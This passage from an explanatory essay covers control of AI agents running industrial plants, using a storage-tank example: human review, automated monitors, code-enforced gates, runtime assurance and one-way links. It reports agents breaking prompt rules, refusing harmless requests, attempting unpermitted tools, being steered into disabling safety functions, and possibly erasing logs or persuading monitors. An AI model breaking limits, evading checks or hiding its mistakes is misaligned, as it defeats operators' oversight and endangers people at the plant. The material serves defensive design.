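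The usual remedy is to send fewer requests to the reviewer. Suppose that a program ranks the requests by risk and sends only the riskiest 10% to a person, while the other 180 take effect without review. If the program misses a fraction m of the dangerous requests and the reviewer catches a fraction c of those that arrive, the number of dangerous actions that pass per shift is

2 × (m + (1 − m)(1 − c))

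| Requests reviewed | Dangerous requests the program misses | Share the reviewer catches | Dangerous actions that pass per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | None, as there is no sorting | 70% | 0.60 |
| All 200 | None, as there is no sorting | 14%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 1.7 |
| Riskiest 20 | 0% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Riskiest 20 | 0% | 85% | 0.30 |
| Riskiest 20 | 6.6% | 70% | 0.69 |
| Riskiest 20 | 6.6% | 85% | 0.41 |
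| Riskiest 20 | 30% | 85% | 0.81 |

Even perfect sorting makes the tank no safer unless the reviewer becomes more careful. There is reason to expect some improvement, because the reviewer now has 36 minutes per request instead of 3.6, and about one request in ten is dangerous instead of one in 100. People are better at finding things that turn up often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), people searching cluttered images for tools found 93% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 70% when only one image in 100 did. The 85% in the table is a guess between those two results.

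The 6.6% comes from a real sorting program. Anthropic reports that the first stage of its automatic check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. On the tank's 200 requests, that stage alone would send about 19 to the reviewer. A second stage, which reasons about whatever the first stage flags, reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. The reviewer would then see only two or three requests a shift. If the reviewer caught 85% of the dangerous actions among them, 0.59 dangerous actions would still pass per shift, almost the same number as when the reviewer read all 200 requests. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions to test on.

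Coding tools are also a poor guide to how well a program would sort a plant's requests. Sorting relies on each dangerous request looking dangerous on its own. Raising the tank's alarm from 8 metres to 8.9 might look like routine tuning, and starting a spare pump like routine filling, but together they leave the operator only seconds between the alarm and the trip. A program that scores each request separately could let both through. The sorting program must also be independent of the agent, as any monitor must.

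Plants could also have agents ask for approval at better times. An operator could approve the plan for a whole delivery before it starts, including the pumps, the maximum inflow and the final level. The agent would then need to ask again only before departing from the plan. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people take requests to approve a plan more seriously. But no one has shown that they are better at spotting dangers in a plan, and a plan covers only events that somebody expected.

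### Who decides when to ask?

Even a reviewer who reads every request carefully has limited influence if the agent decides what to ask and when. Davidovic, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes this argument about war in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The paper considers language-model agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations.

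Earlier systems asked for human input at points that their designers had fixed, such as a certain level of confidence. An agent built on a language model can decide for itself when to ask, a capacity Davidovic calls initiative. It might task another sensor instead, or accept a lower level of confidence because it remembers a similar case. Even if its developers write down when it must ask, the language model still has to interpret the rule.

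The agent also takes over interpretation. It reads incomplete and conflicting reports, decides which to rely on, and gives the person a single account of the situation. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. Because it draws on its memory, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the person watching. That person then can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

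Davidovic argues that human judgement has a real role only if it helps explain why an outcome happened. A prosecutor might charge an innocent person because a police officer passed on the incriminating evidence but left out a video that supported the alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the wrongful charge. A commander who approves a strike based on data that an AI agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

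Davidovic considers three objections:

- People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that the agent changes its plans so much in use that its developers' intentions no longer explain what it does.
- People can supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks only another AI system could keep up, and people would then be judging whether that system works properly rather than the facts about the target.
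- A person still makes the final decision. The prosecutor example is the answer to this.

Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use such agents for these tasks under current and foreseeable conditions, but considers a ban unrealistic. She therefore recommends relying less on human judgement as a safeguard and more on testing, guardrails and parts of the agent's software that no language model interprets. The paper argues from how such agents would behave and doesn't study any in use. Its main example is Lattice, a system made by the defence company Anduril, and Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model.

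How much of this applies to a plant depends on the design. The claim about initiative holds if the agent chooses when to ask. But a plant has a finite list of valves, pumps and settings, so separate software can hold every command to start the second pump until the operator approves it, whatever the agent has concluded. This doesn't help if the agent should slow the filling but does nothing, because there is no command for the operator to approve.

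The claim about interpretation is weaker for the tank, where the level is a number the operator can read from another instrument. It is stronger in a large plant when hundreds of alarms sound at once, because nobody can read them all and the operator depends on a summary. It may also hold for the Californian grid staff who review outage requests with agents' help.

The claim about speed holds on an electricity grid, but not at a tank where the level takes 20 minutes to rise from the alarm to the trip. The biggest difference is in why people want human judgement. Davidovic's reasons are safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. At the tank the main concern is safety, and the trip and the wall can provide much of that even when the operator's approval is meaningless. But they can't be held responsible, so the operator could still become a moral crumple zone, blamed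 for a failure they had little control over.

Plants can also limit the agent's influence over how a request is presented. Suppose the agent asks the operator to approve a second pump "to finish the delivery on time", without mentioning that the inflow will triple. Separate software could fill in the request form from the plant's readings, so the operator would also see that the time between alarm and trip would fall to a third of its current length.

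Some evidence supports hiding an agent's explanation from whoever checks its request, although it comes from an automated check rather than human reviewers. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automated check so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic's engineers included those messages and the outputs of the agent's tools, the check did worse on their test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

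### Keeping the ability to take over

An operator who rejects an agent's plan may have to run the process without it. Studies of other professions partly confirm Bainbridge's prediction that the ability to do so fades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they had practised little. They had more trouble with the kind of thinking an agent would take over from an operator: keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

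A more recent example comes from medicine, where AI helps doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of these before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the decline, but it suggests that skills can fade within months.

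For industrial plants, the closest figures come from a survey of 696 people who work on the security of industrial control systems, run by the SANS Institute, which sells cyber security training. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said their critical processes could keep up safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

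Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The respondents were also security professionals, and some of the 40% may not know what the operators at their own sites can do. Even so, it is worrying if the people who plan for cyberattacks don't know whether the fallback works.

Their bosses were more confident. In a separate, smaller SANS survey of security executives, all who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, with 62% expecting to run temporarily on manual controls. The two surveys used different questions, so the answers don't directly contradict each other. But little testing supports the executives' confidence. Only 14% reported routine technical tests, and only 58% of their emergency exercises required plant managers and front-line operators to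 attend, compared with 83% for IT security staff.

In 2023, SANS found that a higher share of organisations, 56%, had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual way during a cyber incident. This doesn't mean manual operation has become less common since, because having a plan is easier than keeping up production for two days.

Losing the whole control system is also a harder test than switching off one agent. If the tank's old level controller is still in place, the operator can go back to it, as operators can in Google's data centres. If the company has removed the controller to save money, the operator who stops the agent must work the valve by hand. Operators who doubt they can do this will be slow to stop the agent, even when they suspect it is wrong.

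The standard remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time on a simulator. A very basic simulator can teach operators how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

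The SANS survey provides weak evidence that practising recovery helps. Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least once a year and fully include control systems in their business continuity plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day of an attack, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are estimates rather than measured recovery times, and organisations that test may be better run in other ways. Hinton also reports that only 29% test at least annually and 16% have never formally tested.

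Practice costs money, and Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely intervene. A company that installs an agent to cut staff costs will be tempted to cut this training too.

The operator's ability to control the tank would be easy to test. During an ordinary delivery, with the trip in service, the shift supervisor could switch the agent off without warning and time how long the operator takes to get the level under control. If the operator takes longer than the liquid takes to rise from the alarm level to the trip level, the plant should stop counting the operator as a layer of protection until it has slowed the filling or trained the operator further.

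## How can an agent's actions be checked before they are carried out?

People approve requests too readily to be the only check on an agent, so recent designs divide each action among separate components. The agent proposes a command, other software authorises it (sometimes with a person's help), and a third component executes it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for building business agents, puts authorisation and execution in ordinary program code outside the AI model. If the code denies an action, the agent must stop or escalate, and may not try again through another tool or agent.

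The computer scientist James Anderson described this kind of check in 1972 as a "reference monitor", a component that approves or denies every request for access to a system. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) recounts that every access must pass through the monitor, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and engineers must be able to show that it works correctly. A short program that controls access to the tank's pumps could meet all three conditions, but a language model would fail at least the last.

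### Instructions and gates

The easy alternative is to write a rule, such as "Always ask the operator before starting a pump", into the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism could enforce the same rule. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that five of 14 policy layers in production systems relied on the model obeying its prompt.

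In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rules work. They sent an agent requests designed to make it break rules, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. When the agent didn't know the rules, it carried out forbidden actions in more than 98% of these episodes. With the rules in its prompt, it still did so in 13% to 15%, and it refused about 9% of harmless requests. Every violation used a tool the agent was allowed to use, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped none of them. Likewise, a rule that lets an agent use the tank's inlet valve does not limit how far the agent can open it.

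The prompt can't count as a layer of protection, because the model that makes the mistake also applies the rule. This is true even though a failure rate of about one in seven looks close to the one in ten assumed for the operator in the tank's original risk calculation. Prompts do even worse when a rule depends on facts the model can't see. An agent told never to start a pump during maintenance, for example, can't comply if it has no access to the maintenance schedule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this situation and found that putting the rules in the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, and that the rate for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%.

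Shang and colleagues also trained a separate AI model to judge each proposed action. It let violations through in about 8% of the episodes. Such a guard is useful for rules that exist only in ordinary language, but the researchers note that a complete programmed check can be used directly where one exists. Most of the tank's limits are numbers, so a few lines of code can enforce them. Programmed checks need not make the agent less useful. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small ones improved both an agent's safety and its success at the task.

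The same goes for deciding when a person must review an action. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* calls leaving this to the model the critical design mistake and recommends putting the triggers for review in code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise leave the decision to the system's designers or operators.

### Directives that persist

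Operators sometimes need to correct an agent while it works, and usually do so by typing a message. The model may misread the message, or give it less weight as newer text accumulates. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces free text with forms for three kinds of directive. A constraint sets a limit, a priority makes a task more urgent, and a strategy guides the agent's planning, either for a fixed number of rounds or for the whole mission. Software rejects incomplete forms and puts the active directives at the top of every prompt until they expire or the operator lifts them. If two conflict, constraints outrank priorities, which outrank strategies. The agent can read the directives but can't add, change or delete any.

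The researchers tested nine models in eight scenarios with simulated robots on a grid. With the directive, the success rate rose in 18 of the 71 valid comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. In a scenario with an unreachable task, four models' success rates rose from zero to between 50% and 75%. But in another scenario, where an urgent task appeared midway, one model's success rate fell from 80% to zero. A model's size did not predict whether it would benefit from the directive.

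Even the gains are hard to interpret. The models in the control runs received no directive of any kind, so the experiment can't show whether a form works better than the same instruction in plain words.

These directives are still text in a prompt, so the model can ignore them. If the bearing of the tank's second pump is overheating, the operator should tell the agent, so that it plans without the pump, and also remove the pump from the list of equipment the agent may use.

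### Starting a second pump

One command shows how the checks work together. The liquid level in the tank is 6 metres, and one pump is raising the volume by a net 2.5 cubic metres a minute. To finish the delivery sooner, the agent asks to run a second pump for 15 minutes. Running both pumps could raise the net inflow to 7.5 cubic metres a minute, above the plant's limit of 5, so the agent also asks to partly close the inlet valve.

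| Stage | What happens to the request | What the stage can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Typed request | Software accepts only fixed fields: pump, valve position, duration, reason, way to undo | A well-formed request for the wrong thing |
| 2. Identity check | Software confirms which agent sent it and that this agent may request this pump | An attacker who controls the agent |
| 3. Permitted range | Net inflow is at most 5 m³ a minute, and duration at most 20 minutes | Permitted commands that do harm together |
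| 4. Simulation | A model of the tank predicts a final level of 7.5 metres | Errors in the model or in the starting level |
| 5. Human approval | The operator sees the fields, the prediction and the plant's own readings | Dangers that the operator overlooks |
| 6. Execution | A separate program confirms that the approval is still valid and sends the command | A pump or valve that doesn't respond as expected |
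| 7. Log | The program records the request, the approval and the result where the agent can't edit them | Anything in time to prevent it |

The automatic checks come first so they can reject bad requests without using the operator's time. The simulation can also test what happens if something breaks. If the second pump failed to stop, the liquid would reach the alarm level 20 minutes after the start and the trip level 10 minutes later. The operator needs eight minutes to respond to the alarm, so the request passes.

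The operator's approval should cover only this request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud software, in which each approval is tied to a code calculated from the exact command. With such a code, an agent couldn't get approval for 15 minutes of pumping and use it for 50. The approval also expires, which matters at the tank because the first pump keeps running while the request waits. If the operator took 20 minutes to approve the request, the liquid would already be at 7 metres, and 15 minutes of faster filling would take it to 8.5, above the alarm. The executing program should therefore compare the current level with the one in the request before it acts.

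People may be operating the same equipment as the agent. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends a common lock for everything that can change an instrument, including the screens and scripts people use. Without one, an operator might open the inlet valve by hand just as the agent starts the second pump.

These checks don't help if the agent can reach the pump another way. Only the executing program should hold the pump's password, and the pump's controller should reject commands the agent sends by any other route, such as through a shared engineering computer.

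Agents often write short programs instead of single commands, and programs are harder to check. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a gate between an agent and the equipment of a physics laboratory. The gate's automatic review can guarantee safety only for programs whose hardware commands don't depend on measurements made while the program runs. The guarantee would not cover "Start the second pump if the level is below 6 metres", because the level at that point isn't known during the review.

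### A certificate for each action

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, work out authorisation and execution in detail for agents that manage cloud computing. Their agent has no passwords of its own. Software turns each proposal into a "contract" that names the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and the way to reverse it. The software attaches a digital fingerprint of the evidence for the action, so nobody can reuse the approval later in different circumstances. It then calculates a score for the possible consequences:

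score = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the number of things the action could affect, P the extra access it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of undoing it, and U the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the weights (the Greek letters) by replaying past incidents. The score and the owner's policies determine which of six levels the action falls into, from advice only to prohibited. A small reversible action needs only an automatic policy check. Riskier actions also need votes from several automated validators, and high-stakes ones need people's signatures as well.

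If the action passes, the system issues a signed certificate for it. Immediately before execution, a separate program called the broker checks that the certificate's signature is genuine, the contract is the same, the time window is open, the policies are current, nobody has withdrawn the authority, and the system has not changed too much since approval. If the broker can't determine whether someone has withdrawn the authority, it refuses high-consequence actions.

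Refusing an agent's action when in doubt is safe for a pump that fills a tank, but could be dangerous for one that cools a reactor. This is a good reason to keep protection systems out of the approval path.

In tests by He and Yu, a prototype processed 500 proposals five times. The whole prototype ran on one workstation and only simulated the changes to cloud systems. Its scoring chose the same approval path as human experts 96.8% of the time. It handled 68.2% of actions without a person. At that rate, about 64 of the tank's 200 requests a shift would still need a person. The simplest check typically took about two thousandths of a second and the validators' vote about a fifth of a second. Neither delay would matter at the tank.

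The prototype's unsafe admission rate was 0.4%. This isn't a probability of failure on demand, because it depends on how many of the proposals were unsafe. If the 0.4% is a share of all proposals and a tenth of them were unsafe, the system missed 4% of the unsafe ones. If one in 100 was unsafe, it missed 40%.

### Sorting by consequence and reversibility

A score that adds up separate factors can mislead at a physical plant. Bypassing the tank's trip affects one device, exposes no sensitive data and takes a single command to reverse, so it might score low even though it removes a level of defence. He and Yu let policies override the score, and a plant would need policies that explicitly prohibit such actions.

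An action should count as reversible only if its results can be undone, not just the command. An operator can end a bypass in a second, but can't undo a spill that happened during it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sorting agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, agents' authority also depends on the setting. They can change most things freely in a development system, but in a live one they need approval for changes and can't delete anything.

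A version for the tank might look like this, using the five-step scale from read-only access to acting without limits:

| Action | Can the plant undo the result? | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read the level, flows and trip status | Nothing to undo | 1: read only |
| Adjust the inlet valve below 8 metres, with a net inflow of at most 5 m³ a minute | Usually, within minutes | 4: act within limits |
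| Stop the filling | Yes, at the cost of a late delivery | 4: act within limits |
| Set off the trip | Yes, but only a person can reset it | 4: act within limits |
| Start the second pump | Yes, unless the tank overflows | 3: act after approval |
| Change the alarm setting | The setting, but not the lost warning time | 2: advise |
| Silence the alarm, or bypass or reset the trip | Not if an overflow follows | None |
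| Delete log entries | No | None |

No action in the table is on the fifth step. By design, the agent can stop the filling without approval but needs approval to speed it up with another pump.

### Handing over to playbooks

A plant can narrow the agent's choices further with playbooks, which are fixed procedures that people have written, reviewed and tested in advance. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft engineers built for agents that help run networks in hundreds of data centres. More than 20 agents can read from network devices but can't change them. When an agent finds a problem that requires a change, it hands the task to one of more than 60 playbooks, which have limited rights to make changes.

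The system checks an agent's permissions in five layers. The first three control access to the platform, the particular tool, and the function within that tool. The fourth limits the values the agent can enter, and the fifth limits the circumstances in which it can act, for example to an active incident and at most ten devices. An agent never has more access than the person it acts for. Configuration changes need temporary rights, which last at most eight hours and which agents can use only through playbooks. Changes to live systems need approval from several people, and agents cannot start the approval process.

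A "fast filling" playbook for the tank could confirm that the level is at or below 6 metres, set the inlet valve, start the second pump, and stop it after 15 minutes or at 7.5 metres, whichever comes first. The agent could request the playbook but not change its steps. Engineers could test every path through it, much as they test the trip.

This system has results from live operation, whereas He and Yu's prototype made only simulated changes. Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all, but it also wrongly denied 0.3% of legitimate operations. Agents regularly tried to use tools they had not been given, because the models behind them had invented capabilities, which is good evidence for denying everything by default.

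Forty-seven blocked attempts without a miss are still consistent with a miss rate of about 6%, and an attempt that nobody detected would not be counted. An authorised change can also do harm, for example if an agent runs the right playbook at the wrong time.

Like the trip, playbooks cover only events that somebody foresaw. An agent restricted to them can't improvise in an emergency, even though improvising is one of the main reasons to use an agent. The agent may still find the right playbook faster than a person would.

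*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar catalogue of safe actions for industrial networks. Each entry lists the action's side effects, the approval it requires, its maximum duration and how to undo it. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to include, but "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague because it leaves the agent to decide what counts as suspicious.

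### Trying the action on a model of the plant

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system, kept up to date with current measurements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes using one to check the actions of agents that manage computing, power, cooling and networks in data centres. Each agent proposes actions in its own area. A coordinating program checks whether the proposals are compatible and within hard limits, which cannot be exceeded for any gain in performance. The twin then simulates the combined action. Only an action that passes gets a certificate, which expires if the state of the equipment changes before the action is carried out.

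The simulation can reveal dangers that a check of the final settings would miss. For example, two cooling settings may both be safe, but switching between them may briefly overheat the equipment. If the twin is out of service, Cruzes would allow only actions from a short list that engineers had already judged safe. The work is a tutorial with a reference architecture, so it gives reasons for the design rather than test results.

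The tank's twin can be a single line:

final level = starting level + net inflow × time ÷ floor area

For the second pump, this gives 6 + 5 × 15 ÷ 50 = 7.5 metres. The prediction depends on the model using the correct flow through the partly closed inlet valve. If the valve lets through more than expected, and the actual net inflow is 7.5 cubic metres a minute, the liquid will reach 8.25 metres and set off the alarm. If the pumps keep running, the operator will then have 6 minutes 40 seconds before the trip, less than the eight minutes needed.

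Comparing predictions with measurements can expose such errors. After five minutes, the twin would predict a rise of 50 centimetres, but the liquid would have risen by 75. Software could stop the second pump at that point, with the level still at 6.75 metres. Cruzes also uses these differences to correct the twin, which would otherwise match the real equipment less closely as parts wear or people replace them. In a large plant, finding the cause of a small difference is much harder.

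Simulation also takes time. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents propose corrections after a plant fault, and other agents simulate and validate them. If the agents don't find a safe plan within a set time, the safety system takes over. Bilal and colleagues add that evidence that a verification tool works doesn't show that an agent has used it successfully, so a well-proven plant model is only part of the evidence such a system needs.

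### False readings

Even an accurate model makes wrong predictions if it starts from a wrong level. Permission checks don't catch this, because a false reading can come from an authorised sensor in the correct format. One remedy is to check readings against physics. With a net inflow of 5 cubic metres a minute, the tank's level must rise 10 centimetres a minute. If the sensor still shows 6 metres after three minutes, either the reading is wrong or the liquid is going somewhere else.

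*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to agents that schedule maintenance. The software estimates how many more cycles a machine can run, and an attacker who alters the sensor data could make a failing machine look healthy. Remaining life can't go up, and can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle of use, so the checker compares every new estimate with the machine's recent history and refers implausible ones to a person.

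The researchers tested the checker on NASA's simulated data for jet engines. It reduced the share of cases in which an attacker could hide a failing engine without being detected from 15.1% to zero, and the share in which an attacker could raise a false alarm about a healthy engine from 52.9% to 4.6%. It sent 2.7% of genuine readings to a person unnecessarily. Checking only that readings fell within a fixed range of plausible values left both attacks open, so confirming that the tank's reading lies between 0 and 10 metres would not be enough.

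The check covers only what physics constrains. Arunkumar and colleagues report that an attacker could still corrupt other parts of a maintenance order while leaving its urgency correct. A patient attacker could also send false tank readings that rise at exactly the expected rate.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limiting an agent's access leaves fewer actions to check. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Microsoft recommends starting with no permissions and adding each one deliberately. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* suggests a gateway in the control system that shows agents a chosen set of readings and lets them write only to the channels a particular job needs. The gateway limits the agent even if the agent's own tools are faulty.

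Permissions can also be short-lived. If the agent may request the second pump only during the 15 minutes of fast filling, and the tank gets three deliveries a day, the permission exists for 45 minutes a day, or about 3% of the time. A thief who copied the agent's credentials couldn't use them to start the pump at other times, but an attacker who controls the agent itself could wait for the next delivery.

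The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete log entries. Otherwise an agent could remove evidence of its own mistakes, whether or not anyone intended it to.

For agents that only read or advise, a plant can make the connection physically one-way with a data diode. This is usually an optical link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. Readings can leave the OT network, but commands can't come back through the link, even if a password is stolen or the software has a fault. A firewall set to allow only outgoing traffic is weaker, because someone can reconfigure it or exploit a flaw in it. US nuclear plants use data diodes to separate their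 control and safety systems from business networks.

The diode has drawbacks. Most network software needs replies, so programs on each side have to imitate them, and the receiver can't request lost data again. The diode doesn't block other routes into the plant, such as a technician's memory stick or a supplier's remote connection. An operator may also still act on bad advice from an agent on the far side.

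An agent with execution authority needs a way to send requests into the plant. The plant can keep sending readings out through the diode and accept requests through a separate channel that carries only the typed fields. That channel needs the strongest protection because it is the only remote way to reach the pump.

### Harm from permitted commands

Commands that pass the checks individually can still do harm together. Suppose the plant had limited the flow through the inlet valve to 8 cubic metres a minute, on the assumption that 3 always flow out. One permitted command raises the inflow to 8, and another closes the outlet. The net inflow is then 8 instead of 5, and the time between the alarm and the trip falls from 10 minutes to 6 minutes 15 seconds. A limit on the net inflow would have prevented this, because it applies to the commands' combined effect.

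Choosing what to limit is harder across a whole site. An agent might fill 50 tanks at once, each within its own limit, and leave one operator with several alarms to answer in the same ten minutes. Cruzes's coordinating program could catch this only if somebody had included the operator's time among the limits.

Incomplete rules are the hardest weakness to fix, because nobody can test for a rule they haven't thought of. For example, the second pump might draw from a tanker that holds the wrong chemical. The request would have the right format, come from the right agent and stay within the permitted flow, and the twin would correctly predict a level of 7.5 metres. The trip would not react either, because it measures only the level. Unless the form has a field for the tanker's contents, only an operator who knows what the tanker holds could catch the mistake.

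## How can harm be limited once an agent's command reaches the plant?

Some harmful commands will pass every check and take effect. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in electricity grids, cites NRT-Bench, a test in a simulated nuclear control room. Testers playing attackers sent a series of messages that made teams of language-model operators lose critical safety functions. A plant therefore needs protections that work whatever the agent intends, even when an attacker is steering it.

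### Limits that no command can change

The simplest of these protections are mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure overcomes its spring. The storage tank could have an overflow pipe at 9.5 metres that drains surplus liquid into a spare basin. A plate with a small hole, fitted in the inlet pipe, could limit the inflow to 5 cubic metres a minute even if an agent started every pump.

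The trip at 9 metres may contain logic that people can change, so its value depends on who has access to that logic. An agent should have no account, network connection or shared engineering computer through which it could change the trip's settings, bypass it or reset it. The agent can still receive the trip's status over a one-way link and set off the trip through a wire that can do nothing else.

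In 2017, attackers used such a path at a Saudi petrochemical plant to load their own code onto the controllers of its protection system. Each controller had a physical key switch that could have blocked new programs, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed them. A mistake in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down, which prevented an accident.

Fixed limits are crude, however. The plate would slow the filling even when the tank was nearly empty and a faster flow would be harmless. The trip does nothing until the level reaches 9 metres, and then it ends the delivery. A more flexible device would let the agent act freely while the tank is in no danger, and intervene before the level reaches 9 metres.

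### The Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a trusted component checks an untrusted controller during operation and takes over when the process nears its limits. The classic design is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture from the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early account of it.

Simplex has an untrusted controller that normally runs the process, a simple trusted controller on standby, and a decision module that chooses between them. On the tank, the agent would be the untrusted controller and the old level controller would be the trusted one.

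*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The system runs the fast program under restrictions that stop it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks whether the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

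A control system usually can't check whether a command is correct in this way. In Sha's design, the decision module instead checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the process stable after the command, and accepts the command if so. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second, simpler controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years.

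*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles, identifies the switching rule as the hard part. Waiting until the process breaks a limit is too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. The module must therefore switch while the state is still recoverable, meaning the trusted controller can keep the process within its limits from then on.

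*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to allow for the fastest possible change between two checks. Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes two minutes to close, the net inflow falls steadily to zero during that time, and the module checks the level once a minute. At 15 cubic metres a minute, the liquid rises 30 centimetres while the valve closes and can rise another 30 between checks. The module must therefore hand over at 8.4 metres to keep the level from passing 9. The calculation has to use the highest flow the pumps can deliver, because the agent could open the valve fully just after a check. If a plate in the pipe limited the flow to 5 cubic metres a minute, the module could hand over at 8.8 metres instead.

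The designers must also decide when the agent gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the level drops below the switching point, it may immediately raise the level again, and the constant switching will wear out the valve. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which stay with the trusted controller until a separate condition is met, such as an operator deciding that the problem is over.

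The main attraction of Simplex is that its safety argument doesn't depend on the agent. Operators can install a new AI model without proving the system safe again from scratch, which matters when new versions appear every few months. But the argument does depend on the trusted controller and the decision module, and an agent that could edit the decision module could bypass the protection. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software always runs on time. *S3A* (2012) meets the first condition by putting the trusted controller and the decision module on a separate chip, so that they keep working even if malware infects the main controller.

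Two later designs relax or extend the original. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation. In its case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided all collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents, with a rules engine as the decision module and validated engineering software as the fallback.

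### A standard for aircraft

Aviation has a published standard for runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, mainly concerns drones and sets requirements for four parts around an unproven function: an input manager that handles incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function that takes over. Its worked examples include a ground-collision avoidance system like the F-16's and an autopilot that uses machine learning.

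Developers can use the standard for functions that conventional certification can't handle, including commercial software whose source code they don't have. They may also upgrade the unproven function after certification with less new approval work. Each of the surrounding parts must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. A person may serve as either the unproven function or the recovery function. A plant could use the same list of parts for a chemical tank, although the standard doesn't apply there.

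### Shielding

Shielding is a related method from reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of shield. One gives the learning system a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets it choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In a variant of the second kind, the system ranks several actions and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one.

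The running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

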